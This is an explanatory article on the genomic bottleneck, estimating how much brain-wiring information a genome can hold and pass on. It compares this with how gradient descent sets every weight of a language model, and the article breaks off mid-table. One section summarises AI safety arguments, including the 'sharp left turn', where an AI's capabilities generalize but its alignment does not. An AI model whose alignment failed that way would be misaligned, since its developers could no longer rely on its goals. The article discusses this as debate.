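# The genomic bottleneck and its absence in directly trained neural networks

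## How genomes build brains and how gradient descent builds networks

The genomic bottleneck is the limit on how much information about the brain evolution can pass to the next generation through the genome. A large-brained animal's genome holds far less information than a complete list of its brain's connections would require, so parents pass on compact rules for growing a brain, and development and experience supply the detail. By contrast, in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every connection individually, and a copy of the finished network includes all of those adjustments.

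Neuroscientists have asked whether the small genome is part of the reason animals learn so fast. Some writers on AI safety treat human evolution as a preview of how advanced AI will behave. Whether that comparison works depends partly on how much it matters that directly trained networks have no genomic bottleneck.

### From a genome to a rat that knows its way around

A genome is the entire set of DNA instructions in a cell, according to the *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022) of the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). DNA is shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a base pair, made up of two chemical units drawn from four types (A, C, G and T). A always pairs with T, and C with G, so geneticists need to write down only one side of the ladder. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, according to the NHGRI's entry *Base Pair*.

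Genes are stretches of DNA that carry the information for making particular products, mostly proteins. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a cell uses only some of them at a time. In gene expression, a cell reads a gene and makes its product. NHGRI compares the control of this process to an on/off switch combined with a volume knob. Many genes make products that regulate other genes, which is how a single genome can produce both liver cells and nerve cells.

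A brain consists largely of nerve cells, or neurons, and the cells that support them. Each neuron sends signals along a fiber called the axon and receives them on shorter branches called dendrites. One neuron's axon meets another's dendrite at a synapse. As Wessel explains in *Creating Synapses and Supporting Neural Cells*, an electrical signal in the axon releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A neuron adds up these effects from thousands of synapses, and a human brain has trillions of synapses. A brain's abilities depend heavily on which neurons connect and how strongly.

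Development leads from a fertilized egg to that wiring. BrainFacts describes the main steps in *Neural migration and connection making*. Newly formed neurons travel to their places, most of them by inching along supporting cells. Each then grows an axon, whose tip has receptors for surrounding molecules, some of which attract it and some of which repel it. In a large brain, genes supply these guiding molecules and receptors, but no gene specifies an individual synapse. Together they form a wiring rule, a compact instruction that determines many connections at once. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of "connect to your four nearest neighbors", a single short rule that specifies a grid of any size.

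Some of a rat's abilities are in place before it has any experience of the world, while others depend on both inheritance and experience. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, describes many innate responses, including rats' aversion to the smell of fox urine even when they have never met a fox. Mapping a space is an ability of the second kind. The hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, contains place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in one particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a pup explores open ground outside the nest, so the ability to make maps must come from the genome by way of development. The contents of the map come from experience, since the genome does not contain the layout of the places a rat will explore, and the cells take on new places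 whenever the rat enters new surroundings.

Deer mice provide a good test of how much the mother teaches. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and Zador reports that pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Experience also reshapes the wiring itself. *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions* (Changeux, 2012) describes how axons first grow too many branches and then lose some of them, depending on which connections are active. Rats reach their peak synapse density within a few weeks of birth, while humans take more than three years. About half of the connections in an adult human brain form after birth.

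When the rat dies, its maps are lost. Its offspring each inherited half of its genome, which contains no information about the barn, so they have to explore from scratch.

### From random numbers to a language model

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of simple units, loosely modeled on neurons, that pass numbers to one another. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit, so weights play the role of synapses. Zador notes that if every unit connects to every other, a network of N units has about N² weights plus one more number per unit, or roughly a million numbers for a thousand units. These numbers and the network's layout describe the network completely.

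Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a single token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, the loss is 2 bits. At one half it is 1 bit, and at certainty it is zero. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how the loss L would change if that weight alone moved slightly. It then shifts every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

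w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Training repeats this update with each new batch of text. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that each batch yields a separate correction for each of billions or trillions of weights.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, can be compared with the rat pup. It is no longer near the frontier, but its design is public. Its engineers chose the architecture in advance, with 126 layers of units and about 405 billion weights, and training did not change it. The weights began as random numbers, so the model initially contained no grammar or facts and its output was noise.

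In the first stage, pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Most of a language model's knowledge, from spelling to chemistry, enters its weights at this stage, because a network predicts a chemistry textbook better if its weights capture some chemistry. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but not necessarily helpful. For example, it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because the text could be an exam paper.

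In post-training, developers keep adjusting the same weights with different material: example answers, people's judgments about which of two replies is better and, increasingly, problems whose solutions a program can check. This stage mainly shapes the model's behavior, teaching it to answer questions, decline some requests and keep to a certain manner. In recent models, it also considerably improves skill at long chains of reasoning.

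After training, the developer usually freezes the weights. The model can use the text in front of it, but a conversation doesn't change the weights, and nothing from it remains afterwards unless the surrounding software stores notes. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but form no new ones. Every copy of the model starts with everything the original learned in training, whereas a rat pup doesn't inherit its mother's maps.

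### Evolution as an outer loop, learning as an inner loop

The rat's behavior results from two nested optimization processes. Zador calls evolution the outer loop and learning within a lifetime the inner loop. In the outer loop, animals with slightly different genomes grow slightly different brains, some leave more offspring than others, and the mix of genomes in the population shifts. Zador likens this to reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behavior according to a reward. The reward here is the number of offspring, and each step takes a generation. In the inner loop, experience changes one animal's synapses throughout its life. Evolution affects synapses only indirectly, by changing which genomes are passed on to guide the development of the next generation's brains.

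Zador illustrates the advantage of innate ability with two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One is born at 98 percent of adult performance, while the other is born at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. The first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it raises the level an adult can reach, or when the world changes too quickly for selection to follow. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are.

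What an individual learns during its life, in the inner loop, is not passed into its genome. This missing step may be called write-back. Humans partly make up for its absence by teaching one another, though this does not change their DNA. A trained network needs no workaround, because developers copy the same weights that training changes.

This makes it hard to say whether training a network resembles evolution or learning. Zador thinks training has to accomplish what both do, and suggests that "supervised learning", the standard term for training on labeled examples, could as accurately be called "supervised evolution". Others draw the analogy differently. The essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, for instance, compares the genome's indirect influence on an adult brain with developers' influence on a network through their choice of training algorithm and data.

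### The origin of the term

In the 2019 paper, Zador argued that most animal behavior comes from the highly structured brains animals are born with, rather than from clever learning. This contradicted a common belief among AI researchers at the time, that young animals learn so quickly because they have a powerful learning algorithm nobody has yet discovered. The human genome is too small by a factor of at least a million to list every connection in the brain, so it has to encode the inborn structure in compressed form. Zador introduced the phrase "genomic bottleneck" for this compression and proposed that it acts as a regularizer, a constraint that pushes a learner toward simpler solutions.

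The paper's claim that artificial networks fall far short of a four-year-old in language and reasoning has been out of date for some time, but its observation about the genome does not depend on that claim.

Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, call the mismatch "long recognized" and cite work going back to the neurobiologist Roger Sperry in 1963. They use "genomic bottleneck" slightly differently, to mean the mismatch itself rather than the compression it forces. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how far people's brains share a common architecture, calls the mismatch the "genetic information gap".

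In 1973, Changeux and colleagues published a theory of how brains could become so much more complex while the number of genes barely changed. According to Changeux's later review, mice and humans both have about 20,000 to 25,000 genes, but a mouse has some 40 million neurons and a human 50 to 100 billion. Changeux's explanation gives experience a large role, because development produces more connections than the brain will keep and activity selects among them. Zador emphasizes what is already present at birth. The two accounts are compatible, since genetic rules can build the initial connections and activity can prune them, but they lead to quite different guesses about how much of a mind a genome determines.

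### Why AI safety writers took it up

The idea entered AI safety through an argument about human evolution. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that AI systems' capabilities will generalize further than their alignment, meaning that their skills will carry over to unfamiliar situations but their disposition to do what their developers intended will not. His main analogy is with our own species, in which natural selection favored whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an individual's genes in later generations, counting copies carried by relatives. Selection left people with hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough in ancestral conditions. Humans later landed on the moon without having been selected for rocket engineering. Their motives did not shift toward fitness, even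 once they could understand the concept, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a point at which an AI's capabilities generalize quickly and widely, far beyond its training conditions, but its alignment does not. This can happen without the AI redesigning itself, since humans surpassed other animals without redesigning their own brains.

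Human evolution is evidence about AI only to the extent that AI training shares whatever features of evolution produced the human result, and the genomic bottleneck is one proposed reason to think it does not. Selection could shape human motives only indirectly, through a small genome and the process of development, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight. People may have ended up with hunger instead of a concern for fitness because a genome could not specify anything closer to fitness, in which case the human example would be weak evidence about a network that training shapes directly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasizes the two loops of evolution and learning within a lifetime. He argues that human capabilities took off when culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost at death, and that AI training has no comparable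 loss to recover. But the missing bottleneck can also be a reason for pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small genome favored a simple way of making people seem like good friends, which was to make them actually be good friends, and that gradient descent has much less need of that shortcut because it has room for vastly more patterns.

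## The storage limit of the genome

The storage limit is the number of bits a genome can hold. One bit settles a yes-or-no choice, and picking one of DNA's four chemical units takes two such choices, so each base pair stores at most 2 bits. For the human genome that gives

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 750 megabytes.

Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, about the size of an hour of streaming video. Each person carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little information.

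### The genome against a list of connections

A complete list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. Each entry in the list has to name the neuron at the receiving end, and picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. So the list comes to

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes.

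The list is about 600,000 times larger than the genome's capacity of 6 × 10⁹ bits. Zador's "at least six orders of magnitude", or a millionfold, is slightly too high on the paper's own figures. Shuvaev and colleagues give a more accurate range of "5 to 6 orders of magnitude". They count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and estimate that its roughly 10¹⁰ neurons would need at least 10¹⁵ bits. Lachi, Huang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, get "about six orders" partly because they round the genome down to 10⁹ bits.

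The result depends a little on how the list is written. Recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits per entry, though Zador doubts that brains set strengths very precisely, since synapses are noisy. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) uses longer, 64-bit labels for the neurons and estimates a total of 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits, about two million times the genome's capacity. Even one bit per synapse, far too little to specify where the synapse goes, would require 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

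The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain are wired almost alike. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a table with one yes-or-no entry for every pair of neurons needs 302² ≈ 9 × 10⁴ bits, or 11 kilobytes, or a small multiple of that if it also records connection strengths. The worm's genome has about 10⁸ base pairs and can hold up to 2 × 10⁸ bits, about two thousand times what the yes-or-no table needs. Zador treats the worm as the extreme case in which a genome can encode a lookup table, with an explicit entry for every connection. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's, but the human connection list is about 40 billion times longer than the worm's table.

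### Rules and lookup tables

The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits assumes that no part of the wiring can be predicted from the rest. This is true of an arbitrary diagram but not of the nearest-neighbor grid. Listing the grid's connections, four for each of 10¹¹ neurons, would take 4 × 10¹¹ entries of 37 bits each, or nearly 2 terabytes, but a one-line rule can generate them all. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is called its Kolmogorov complexity. The grid's is very low, while an arbitrary diagram has no description much shorter than the full list of its connections.

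A genome of 3 billion base pairs can take 4^(3×10⁹), or 2^(6×10⁹), forms. If everything outside the genome stays the same, the genome can produce at most that many wiring diagrams. A diagram listed in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits can take 2^(3.7×10¹⁵) forms, so evolution could produce almost none of them. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) treats the genome's finite capacity as the main evidence that some compact description of brain wiring exists.

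Actual wiring rules are more complex than the grid. Besides the molecules that guide axons, Shuvaev and colleagues mention modules that repeat across a brain region. Other models assign connections by cell type instead of by individual cell. A brain with 1,000 types of neuron has a million ordered pairs of types, and storing one 8-bit connection probability for each pair takes 1 megabyte, whether the brain has a million neurons or a hundred billion. Lachi and colleagues' model stores an average strength and a spread for each pair of types, then draws every connection at random from that distribution.

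Even the table of types can shrink. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) suggests, as a next step for research, deriving it from a smaller number of genes. Each of t cell types has a profile over g genes, with g smaller than t, and a g × g table of interactions between genes determines which types connect. The table of types is then a product of three matrices:

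(t × g) · (g × g) · (g × t)

With 1,000 types and 50 genes, the three matrices contain 102,500 numbers in place of a million.

Rules like these can specify repetitive structure with very little information, but it is less clear how much specific knowledge they can encode. Shuvaev and colleagues caution that simple developmental rules don't typically yield networks capable of complex general computation, and that a repeated module cannot directly encode something like a spider's ability to build a web. A short description can also take an enormous amount of computation to carry out. Zador's example is the instruction to find, given the rules of Go, the network that plays the game as well as possible.

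### How much of the genome concerns the brain

Wiring rules have to share the genome's 750 megabytes with instructions for the rest of the body, and with a great deal of DNA that seems to do nothing. Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed the consequences in a published chat about where human morality comes from (Scott Alexander is a blogger who writes about psychiatry and AI). Yudkowsky supposed that 90 percent of the genome is junk and that 10 percent of the remainder consists of "neural wiring algorithms":

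750 MB × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 MB.

On this estimate, every innate feature of the human mind has to fit into 7.5 megabytes, including whatever makes people better at spotting cheats than at solving the same logic problem with letters and numbers. The full list of connections would be about 60 million times longer. Both fractions were rough guesses made in conversation, but each can be checked against genomic data.

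Mutations in DNA that does nothing are harmless, so they accumulate as species diverge. Where the sequence matters, selection removes many of them. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species and compared the amount of change at each position with that in ancient repeated sequences that evolve almost freely. They found that selection has limited change in at least 332 million bases of the human genome, or 10.7 percent. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, had estimated 8.2 percent. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, divides the 332 million bases by a slightly shorter genome length and gets 11.6 percent.

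At 2 bits per base, 332 million bases hold 83 megabytes, compared with Yudkowsky's estimate of 75. The true amount could be higher because the comparison can miss sequences that became useful only recently, in one branch of the mammals. It could also be lower because many of these positions tolerate more than one letter and so store less than 2 bits. Counting all biochemical activity as function would give a much bigger total, but Ponting is skeptical of that approach. Of 15.6 million sites where gene-regulating proteins bind to human DNA, 88 percent show no sign of conservation across mammals.

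The second fraction, Yudkowsky's tenth, is much less certain. The Human Protein Atlas reports in *The human brain proteome* that 15,331 of 20,162 protein-coding genes, or 76 percent, are active in the brain. Only 2,197, about 11 percent of all protein-coding genes, are markedly more active there than in other tissues, and 97 are active only in the brain. A tenth is therefore about right if only the genes with markedly higher activity in the brain count. But the brain also depends on genes it shares with other organs, such as ANK1, whose activity is elevated in skeletal muscle. Applying the 76 percent figure to Yudkowsky's 75 megabytes gives 57 megabytes instead of 7.5.

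Neither percentage really measures wiring. Many of the brain's distinctive genes make parts that synapses use to send signals, and have no obvious role in determining which neurons connect. The atlas also leaves out the DNA that controls when and where genes switch on. Yet 80 percent of the individual bases that Christmas and colleagues could identify as constrained lie outside protein-coding DNA. Other guesses fall in between. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a press report that a reader quoted on Slashdot (2010), put the compressed genome at 50 megabytes and assigned half of that to the brain. The neural share could plausibly be from several megabytes to several dozen, and the connection list would still be millions of times larger.

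### What cells and surroundings contribute

Kurzweil's calculation assumed that the genome contains the design of the brain. The biologist PZ Myers called this false in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Myers argued that the genome contains molecular tools with some conditional logic, which lets cells respond to one another and to a complex environment, and that the brain develops through those interactions. In a follow-up, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers added that counting the transistors in a processor reveals nothing about how much information is in the software it runs.

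This is a good objection to using the genome's size to measure how hard a brain is to understand or simulate, as Kurzweil wanted to. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and here the machine is a living egg cell, then a growing embryo, then an animal that can see. The objection is weaker against the storage limit as a claim about inheritance. The laws of chemistry are the same for a mouse and a human, so they cannot account for the difference between the two brains, and the mother's genes specify most of the machinery in the egg cell.

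The environment is a harder case because it does supply information. Yudkowsky draws an analogy with animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold is only a signal, and the complex instructions for growing fur are already in the animal. An animal from a species without those instructions would not grow a thick coat in the cold. Yudkowsky argues that growing fur in response to cold takes more innate complexity than growing it regardless of temperature. The analogy works for inherited responses that a signal switches on, but not for a person's vocabulary or knowledge of a city, where the content comes from outside. Yudkowsky agrees that an adult brain holds far more information than its wiring algorithms do.

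A 2010 post at The NESS, a skeptics' site, read Kurzweil charitably as separating the brain's design from memories and other contents, but argued that even the design depends on interaction with the environment. Some circuits in simpler animals develop without sensory experience. Lachi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers blocked all activity in the neurons of developing fish. Once activity returned, the fish could immediately swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. This is weak evidence about human cortex, because much of the human brain's wiring forms after birth.

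Chance also accounts for some of the detail in a finished brain. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* points to random variation in gene expression and other developmental noise, which make the exact wiring impossible to predict from the genome. Lachi and colleagues describe a genome as specifying an ensemble of possible wiring diagrams. Much of the connection list records accidents and experiences that no genome would need to specify, because many different diagrams would make an equally good brain. The 600,000-fold gap therefore proves that the genome does not contain the list, but greatly overstates how much information an animal would have to inherit to start life with a working brain.

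### Whether storage holds evolution back

The human genome seems to have plenty of spare room. If only about a tenth of it has a function that depends on its sequence, a cell copies more than 650 megabytes of apparently unused DNA each time it divides. Genomes can also be much larger. Zador cites the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of the human one. *The genomes of all lungfish inform on genome expansion and tetrapod evolution* (Schartl, Woltering and colleagues, 2024) reports that the genome of a relative, the South American lungfish, has about 91 billion base pairs, roughly 30 times the human total. Eighteen of its 19 chromosomes are each longer than the entire human genome.

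None of this would make room for a list of every connection in a human brain. A genome 40 times the size of ours holds 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits, about 15,000 times too few for the list. Storing all of it would take some 600 kilometers of DNA in every cell. There is ample room for more wiring rules, however, and people have drawn different conclusions from that.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth infers that genome size is not a tight constraint. If passing on more information through the genome had generally improved fitness, evolution should already have done so, since the genome had room for it. Zador instead argues that because the human genome could have been much larger, its limited capacity may be "a feature rather than a bug", useful as a regularizer.

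Lungfish show why extra DNA is a poor guide to extra information. Schartl and colleagues found 19,777 protein-coding genes in the South American species, about as many as humans have, and about 90 percent of its genome consists of repeated sequences. Most of the genome's growth came from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Over the past 100 million years, they have added the equivalent of a human genome every 10 million years, apparently because the lungfish's defenses against them have weakened. According to the biology blog Sandwalk (2024), this is consistent with the standard explanation of junk DNA, in which such elements multiply and then decay as mutations disable them. *Relaxation of Natural Selection in the Evolution of the Giant Lungfish Genomes* reports signs of weakened selection in the lungfish's genes as well, and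 proposes that the giant genomes grew because little constrained their size.

Wentworth's conclusion still holds if it is only about space. But having room for more inherited information doesn't mean it would have been easy to maintain. Junk DNA can mutate freely without harming the animal, whereas a useful sequence lasts only if selection keeps removing the mutations that damage it, and selection can remove only a limited number each generation.

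Zador's suggestion that the small genome is a useful feature is harder to defend, because it requires the genome's size to be what forces wiring rules to be compact. A genome that is mostly junk has room for much longer rules, and the lungfish evidence suggests that genome size depends largely on how well a species suppresses transposable elements. The rules may well be compact, and compactness may well help, but the genome's total storage is unlikely to be the reason they are compact.

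## Limits on writing to the genome and reading from it

If the human genome has spare room, something other than storage must keep a parent's knowledge out of it. Commenters suggested several explanations in a 2021 discussion on an AI alignment forum. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had written that the genomic bottleneck makes every person relearn what their parents knew. After Wentworth's objection about genome size, other commenters replied that size was irrelevant. One pointed to selection, which can remove only a limited number of harmful mutations per generation. Another pointed to development, because genes affect the mind only indirectly. A third thought the real problem was that nothing a mind learns changes the genome.

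Ngo thought three different limits were relevant. It is hard to get information into a genome, it is hard to get it out into a child's brain, and a large genome is a burden to carry, though Ngo doubted that this burden mattered most. Ngo also offered a rival explanation, that inheriting more knowledge may not be very useful, in which case the whole bottleneck idea would be wrong.

Two separate obstacles limit how information gets into a genome. What an organism learns during its life is not written back to its genome, and natural selection can add or maintain only a limited number of bits per generation, which is the writing limit. The reading limit arises because genes shape a mind only through development.

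### Bits per generation

Suppose each parent has n offspring, counting every child as half of one for each of its two parents, and the population stays the same size. On average, one of the n survives to reproduce. If genes alone decided which one, the result would be a choice among n possibilities, and such a choice conveys at most

log₂ n bits.

This bound also applies outside biology. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves it for a developer who runs the same training several times and keeps one result. Choosing among eight runs adds at most 3 bits. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky calculates the same figure for a couple with 16 children, of whom 2 survive.

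With n = 4, selection supplies 2 bits per generation. At 25 years per generation, 250,000 generations take a little over 6 million years, roughly the time since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Over that period the total is

250,000 × 2 bits = 500,000 bits ≈ 60 kilobytes,

or about one part in 12,000 of what the genome can hold. Those 60 kilobytes have to pay for every change selection made to teeth, skin and the immune system as well as to the brain.

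Real selection falls short even of this. Many animals die through bad luck, which conveys nothing about their genes, and some of the remaining selection goes into upkeep against mutations. One commenter in the 2021 discussion estimated that a genome loses function whenever

(useful bits) × (mutation rate per base pair) > log₂ n.

Humans acquire roughly one new mutation per 100 million base pairs per generation. If each of the 332 million bases that selection has conserved holds 1 bit, mutation removes about 3.3 bits per generation, more than the 2 bits that selection among four offspring supplies. Yet human genes have kept working, so this simple accounting must be too strict somewhere.

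### What recombination changes

The accounting follows a single line of descent, but in a sexual species, recombination shuffles the parents' DNA, so useful variants from different ancestors can end up in the same child. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay modeled how this affects the speed of evolution. Worden (2022) describes the model in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* to dispute it. In the model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. Every generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation, consistent with log₂ 2 = 1.

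With recombination, the gain per generation is on the order of √G bits. Among random genomes, the number of good bits varies with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the lower half of the population raises the average by an amount of that order, and recombination then restores much of the spread, so selection can raise the average again. If G is 10⁸, the gain is on the order of 10,000 bits.

In 1995, Worden had already published a limit of log₂(N/2) bits for a pair with N offspring, which is the log₂ n bound in other symbols. Worden thinks MacKay's model is too unrealistic to overturn this limit. Enzymes often work in chains, where one failure stops the whole process, so their contributions to fitness multiply instead of adding. Brains are at least as demanding, because a circuit may need neurons of one type to connect to a second type but not to a third.

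Worden's example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits of design and gives its owners 20 percent more offspring. Suppose it evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2 percent more offspring. Each stage needs about 130 generations to spread from one individual in 16 to half the population. The whole organ takes 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the wait for the right mutations. For brains, Worden allows a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, which limits the inherited design of any animal's brain to about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, well below even Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes.

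Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound:

bits gained per generation ≤ k · N · C

N is the size of the population. C measures how much fitness varies within it. If half of each generation dies because of its genes, C is 1 bit. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The bound is much higher than the early ones because selection acts many times in each generation, once for every parent of every new individual.

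A population gets near this ceiling only when selection on each variant is weak. Strong selection mostly affects how fast a variant spreads and has little effect on whether it eventually takes over the population. When selection is extremely strong, the factor N disappears and the old limit applies again.

Hledík and colleagues illustrate the bound with 10,000 individuals and a C of 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. Over the 250,000 generations of the earlier example, the same rate would give 19 megabytes, 300 times the 60 kilobytes.

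Maintaining information also takes less selection. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites maintained 88 bits at a C of 0.0012. Under the commenter's inequality, this would have required 0.044 bits per generation, about 37 times as much. Wentworth had argued in the discussion that each base pair takes a fixed amount of selection to maintain, so maintenance sets no upper limit. This is nearly right for weakly selected sites. The selection required still adds up across sites, but each site needs so little that in typical populations genome size, or something else, should become limiting first.

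MacKay and Worden may each be right about different traits. Many human traits depend on large numbers of variants whose small effects roughly add up, and selection can change such traits quickly. A new circuit that is useless until all its parts fit together is much more like Worden's sense organ. So the writing limit seems to constrain selection much less when it adjusts a working brain than when it adds complex new circuits.

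### What genes can install in a brain

The commenter who blamed development claimed that a genome can encode something like "be more interested in people" but not instructions for adding numbers. Another participant replied that genes program many specific behaviors in animals.

The genome does seem able to specify an interest in people, or at least in faces. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they encounter them, according to Zador, and human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth. Whose faces they learn to recognize depends on experience.

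The burrowing of deer mice and their relatives is harder to describe as an interest. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises to just below the surface. The common deer mouse digs a short, simple burrow. According to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*, mice from lines kept in laboratories for several generations still dig their own species' burrow, and the oldfield mouse's complex burrow probably evolved through changes at only a handful of places in the genome. Some of these places affect the length of the entrance tunnel, and others affect whether the mouse digs an escape tunnel.

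A few mutations can do this because most of the machinery for digging was already there. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* notes that all the mice in this group dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs. The mutations change how far the animal digs and whether it starts another tunnel, but they don't have to specify how to dig. Worden describes a similar effect in an imaginary mole. If a single gene had switched off the growth of its eyes but the instructions for building them had survived, its descendants could regain eyes within a few generations, far faster than the writing limit would allow for evolving them from scratch.

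Newborn foals walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time to practice the precise coordination of four legs that walking requires. This suggests that genes can install some skills as well as interests. Ngo raised the similar example of newborn deer and pointed out that they presumably evolved the ability over a very long time. Walking also poses much the same problem in every generation, on legs that grow from the same genome.

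Workers in some honeybee colonies resist disease by opening the wax cells of diseased young and removing them. One participant attributed this behavior to a single gene, but more than one is involved. *Behavioral and molecular studies of quantitative differences in hygienic behavior in honeybees* describes a version aimed specifically at young with parasitic mites. *Natural selection, selective breeding, and the evolution of resistance of honeybees* traces the genetic research. Early work by Rothenbuhler fitted two recessive genes, which take effect only when a bee inherits them from both parents. Later studies found signs of more, and Harpur and colleagues listed 73 candidates. Most of the candidates help regulate genes involved in the development of neurons, which could make the bees more sensitive to the smell of dead young. If so, the genes act much as the first commenter supposed, by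 adjusting what the animal notices.

Toolmaking is a better test of the reading limit than arithmetic, because ancestral animals gained little from adding written numbers and so were not selected for that skill. A commenter guessed that a small number of mutations over a few million years could not hardwire the hand movements for chipping flint into blades. Our ancestors benefited from stone tools for that long, yet people still have to learn to make them. This is consistent with a reading limit, but also with slow writing to the genome, or with copying a skilled neighbor having worked well enough.

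The behaviors that genes can encode appear to depend on what development already provides. A few genetic changes can make an animal notice a smell more readily or dig a longer tunnel, and evolution can build a gait over long periods. It is much harder to see how genes could encode a behavior in terms of concepts the brain has yet to learn, because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them.

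### Why a parent's learning dies with it

Offspring develop from eggs and sperm, and no known process carries the synaptic changes made by learning into the DNA of these cells. For a rat to pass on its learned map of a barn, its body would have to detect which connections had changed, determine which edits to the genome would make a new brain grow the same connections, and make those edits in its eggs or sperm.

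Even an engineer with perfect tools would struggle to write a memory into the genome, because a wiring rule affects all the neurons of a type at once, while a memory may depend on an arbitrary set of synapses scattered among them. The limit on reading from the genome therefore partly explains why learned changes are not written back to it, since a genome that listed every connection could at least record what had changed.

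A learned skill can still become more innate over many generations. Animals whose genes happen to make the skill easier to learn leave more offspring, so later generations need to learn less of it. But this information enters the genome through selection, no faster than the writing limit allows.

### Bits per token and bits per reward

In pretraining, a token supplies at most −log₂ p bits of information, which is the model's loss on it, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), puts the ceiling at about 16 bits, enough to pick one token out of a typical vocabulary. It falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and is around 3 for most of pretraining. A single token can therefore supply more information than a generation of selection does in the example with four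 offspring.

Reinforcement learning, or RL, which developers use in post-training, is much closer to natural selection in this respect. The model may write thousands of tokens while working on a problem, and then a checker marks the answer right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result conveys

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A reward that records only success or failure provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, it provides 0.08 bits on average. The updates also become noisier as successes become rarer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that when only successes earn a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio cannot exceed the square root of the success rate. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that limit is 0.01.

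Ord estimates that reasoning models of 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and that training on the hardest tasks they could manage would take about a million tokens per attempt. At one bit per attempt, that is between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a bit per token. An animal's survival is a similar signal, because it is a single outcome that follows a long series of actions and doesn't show which of them mattered.

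The totals differ just as widely. The pretraining figures below are Ord's rough estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The two RL totals come from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*.

| Process | Bits per step, at most | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lineage, four offspring per parent | 2 per generation | 250,000 | 60 kilobytes |
| Human population, weak selection | 600 per generation | 250,000 | 19 megabytes |
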